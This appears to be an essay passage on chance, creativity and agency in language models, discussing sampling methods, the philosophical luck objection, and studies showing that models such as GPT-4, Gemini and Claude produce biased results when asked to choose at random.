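Whether the story is still creative depends on whether the judges consider only the story or also how it was made. In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi separate two approaches. A functionalist approach considers only whether the product is new, surprising and valuable. An ontological approach also considers the process, the person and the surrounding culture. They argue that agents built on language models are creative in the functionalist sense, though not at the highest level, but lack important parts of creativity in the ontological sense. A library that wants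 good stories for its newsletter could reasonably take the first approach. If it wants to find promising local writers, it needs the second, because the girl at the door is very little evidence of Omar's ability.

Artists have long used chance openly. Price's *When You Cut Into the Model the Future Leaks Out* recounts how the painter Brion Gysin accidentally sliced through some newspapers in a Paris hotel in 1959 and noticed the odd sentences that the pieces made. The novelist William Burroughs turned this into a method of cutting up pages and rearranging them. Most of the results were nonsense, and the skill lay in recognising the few that weren't. A writer who keeps one combination in a thousand contributes only about ten bits of information by selecting it, but that selection may be most of the art. Burroughs published his method, so readers could know that chance had helped produce the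 text.

People can also decide where chance enters a text. Count Bayesie's *Making LLMs Better at Creative Writing using Entropy*, a blog post by an AI engineer, describes a sampling method that favours words which leave the story many ways to continue. It multiplies each word's probability by a score between 0 and 1 for how open the next step would be, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose "woman" scores 0.2, "man" 0.3 and "child" 0.9. The products are 0.14, 0.06 and 0.09, so after rescaling, the chance of a child opening the door rises from 10% to 31%. The engineer found the resulting stories refreshing, though that is one person's impression of a few samples. If Omar had used this method, some of the credit for the girl would belong to the engineer, who built an idea of a good story into the method and so made a child about three times as likely.

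### Whether chance could supply agency

Some people might see the random draw as the thing that frees a model from its programming. Philosophers have debated a similar idea about people. Some hold that nobody acts freely if the past already settles what they will do, and they hope that some of what happens in the brain is undetermined. The *luck objection* is that this wouldn't help:

1. If a choice is undetermined, the person could have chosen differently with exactly the same past, character and reasons.
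2. So nothing about the person explains why she chose one option rather than the other.
3. A difference that nothing about her explains is a matter of luck.
4. Luck doesn't give anyone control.

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen imagined God returning the world a thousand times to the moment before a woman decides whether to lie. If she lies in about half of the replays, it starts to look like luck that she told the truth the first time. Unlike a person's decision, a prompt can actually be rerun. If the foundation manager ran hers 100 times, about 20 of the letters would blame the theatre's proposal, and nothing about her or the theatre would explain why she had sent one of those rather than one of the others.

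Robert Kane, who defends undetermined free choices, replied with the example of a businesswoman who sees an assault on her way to an important meeting. She wants to help and she wants to get to the meeting, and it is undetermined which she will do. Kane argues that either way, she will have done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons. This is a good reply to the third and fourth steps, but it depends on the businesswoman already having reasons for both options and making an effort. In the grant letter, nobody had a reason to criticise the budget, so Kane's reply does not apply.

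Many philosophers think people can act freely even if everything they do is determined. On their view, switching a model between greedy decoding and sampling couldn't give it agency or take it away. They and their opponents can therefore agree that a random number generator doesn't create an agent.

But the draw doesn't show that a model lacks agency either, because brains are noisy too. When a signal reaches the junction between two nerve cells, it only sometimes releases a chemical messenger. Keshet is right that randomness adds indeterminacy and not authorship, but this is equally true of noise in the brain, and people can still be the authors of what they say.

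What happens after the random event matters more. A man who calls his new partner by his former partner's name usually notices and apologises. A program that checked each draft against the foundation's files could have caught the randomly drawn sentence about the budget. If neither the program nor the manager checks the draft, the random draw determines what the final text says about the budget.

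People also use chance deliberately. A tax office may pick some returns to audit at random, so that nobody can predict which ones it will examine. The officials choose the odds and leave the selection of individual returns to chance. A program could carry out this policy for them only if it could produce the odds they asked for.

### Asking a model to be random

Language models are bad at choosing at random. Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked several older models to flip a coin. Llama 3 answered "heads" in all 660 flips at temperatures from 0 to 1, and GPT-4 said "heads" 89% of the time at temperature 1. People are bad at it too, and start about 80% of their imaginary sequences with heads. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, a person's first flip about 0.7, GPT-4's answer about 0.5 and Llama 3's none.

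Newer models have the same problem. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, had three Gemini models act as a security guard who inspects one of four servers. The prompt said that each server should be equally likely, so that an attacker couldn't exploit a pattern. If the guard chose this way, an attacker would succeed 75% of the time. The models could explain that the choice should be random, but each neglected at least one server. An attacker who noticed this would succeed between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time.

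*UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam et al., 2026) tested this more broadly with 448 tasks, such as shuffling a list or giving a possible number of faulty parts in a batch. A model passed a task if a statistical test showed no clear difference between 100 of its answers and genuinely random ones. An ordinary random number generator would pass every task. The best model, Nemotron-3 Super, passed 32.64%, GPT-5.4 passed 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 5%. Stronger models have come out since.

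Users are unlikely to notice the problem, because each answer looks fine by itself. When the researchers compared only two answers per task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 98% of the time.

The distortions come from the model's probabilities, not from the sampling procedure, which draws according to them. The model doesn't make "heads" and "tails" equally probable just because the prompt calls for a fair coin. Abaskohi and colleagues examined one model closely and found the same distortions in its probabilities as in its answers. Raising the temperature to 1.2 lifted Nemotron's score on part of the test from about 35% to 40%, and letting it reason first added about one point.

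Post-training seems to make the bias worse. When Gu and colleagues asked for a random digit, the post-trained version of one small model put 66% of its probability on a single digit, while its base model gave every digit between 5% and 14%.

Gu and colleagues found that putting a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt largely solves the problem. They asked models for a random colour from a list of seven. Given 0.639, a model can multiply it by seven to get about 4.5, skip the first four colours and answer with the fifth, purple. Large enough models did this reliably. They could also follow more complicated odds, but made mistakes when the calculation became too hard. When a model had to make up the number itself, the bias returned, because it favoured some numbers over others.

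The outside number doesn't give the model any more agency, because the calculation is fixed, the number settles the result, and the person who wrote the prompt chose the odds. But with the number, that person can use chance as they intended, and anyone who knows the number can check the answer.

This would matter if three applicants tied for the foundation's last grant and the manager asked a chatbot to pick one at random. Gu and colleagues found that changing the order of a list can change which items a model favours, so the winner might get the money because they were second on the list. The other two would think they had lost a fair draw, when the model's bias had decided the result. If the manager rolled a die instead, with two numbers for each applicant, she still wouldn't choose the winner herself, but she would have chosen the method and could tell the other two exactly what their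 chances had been.
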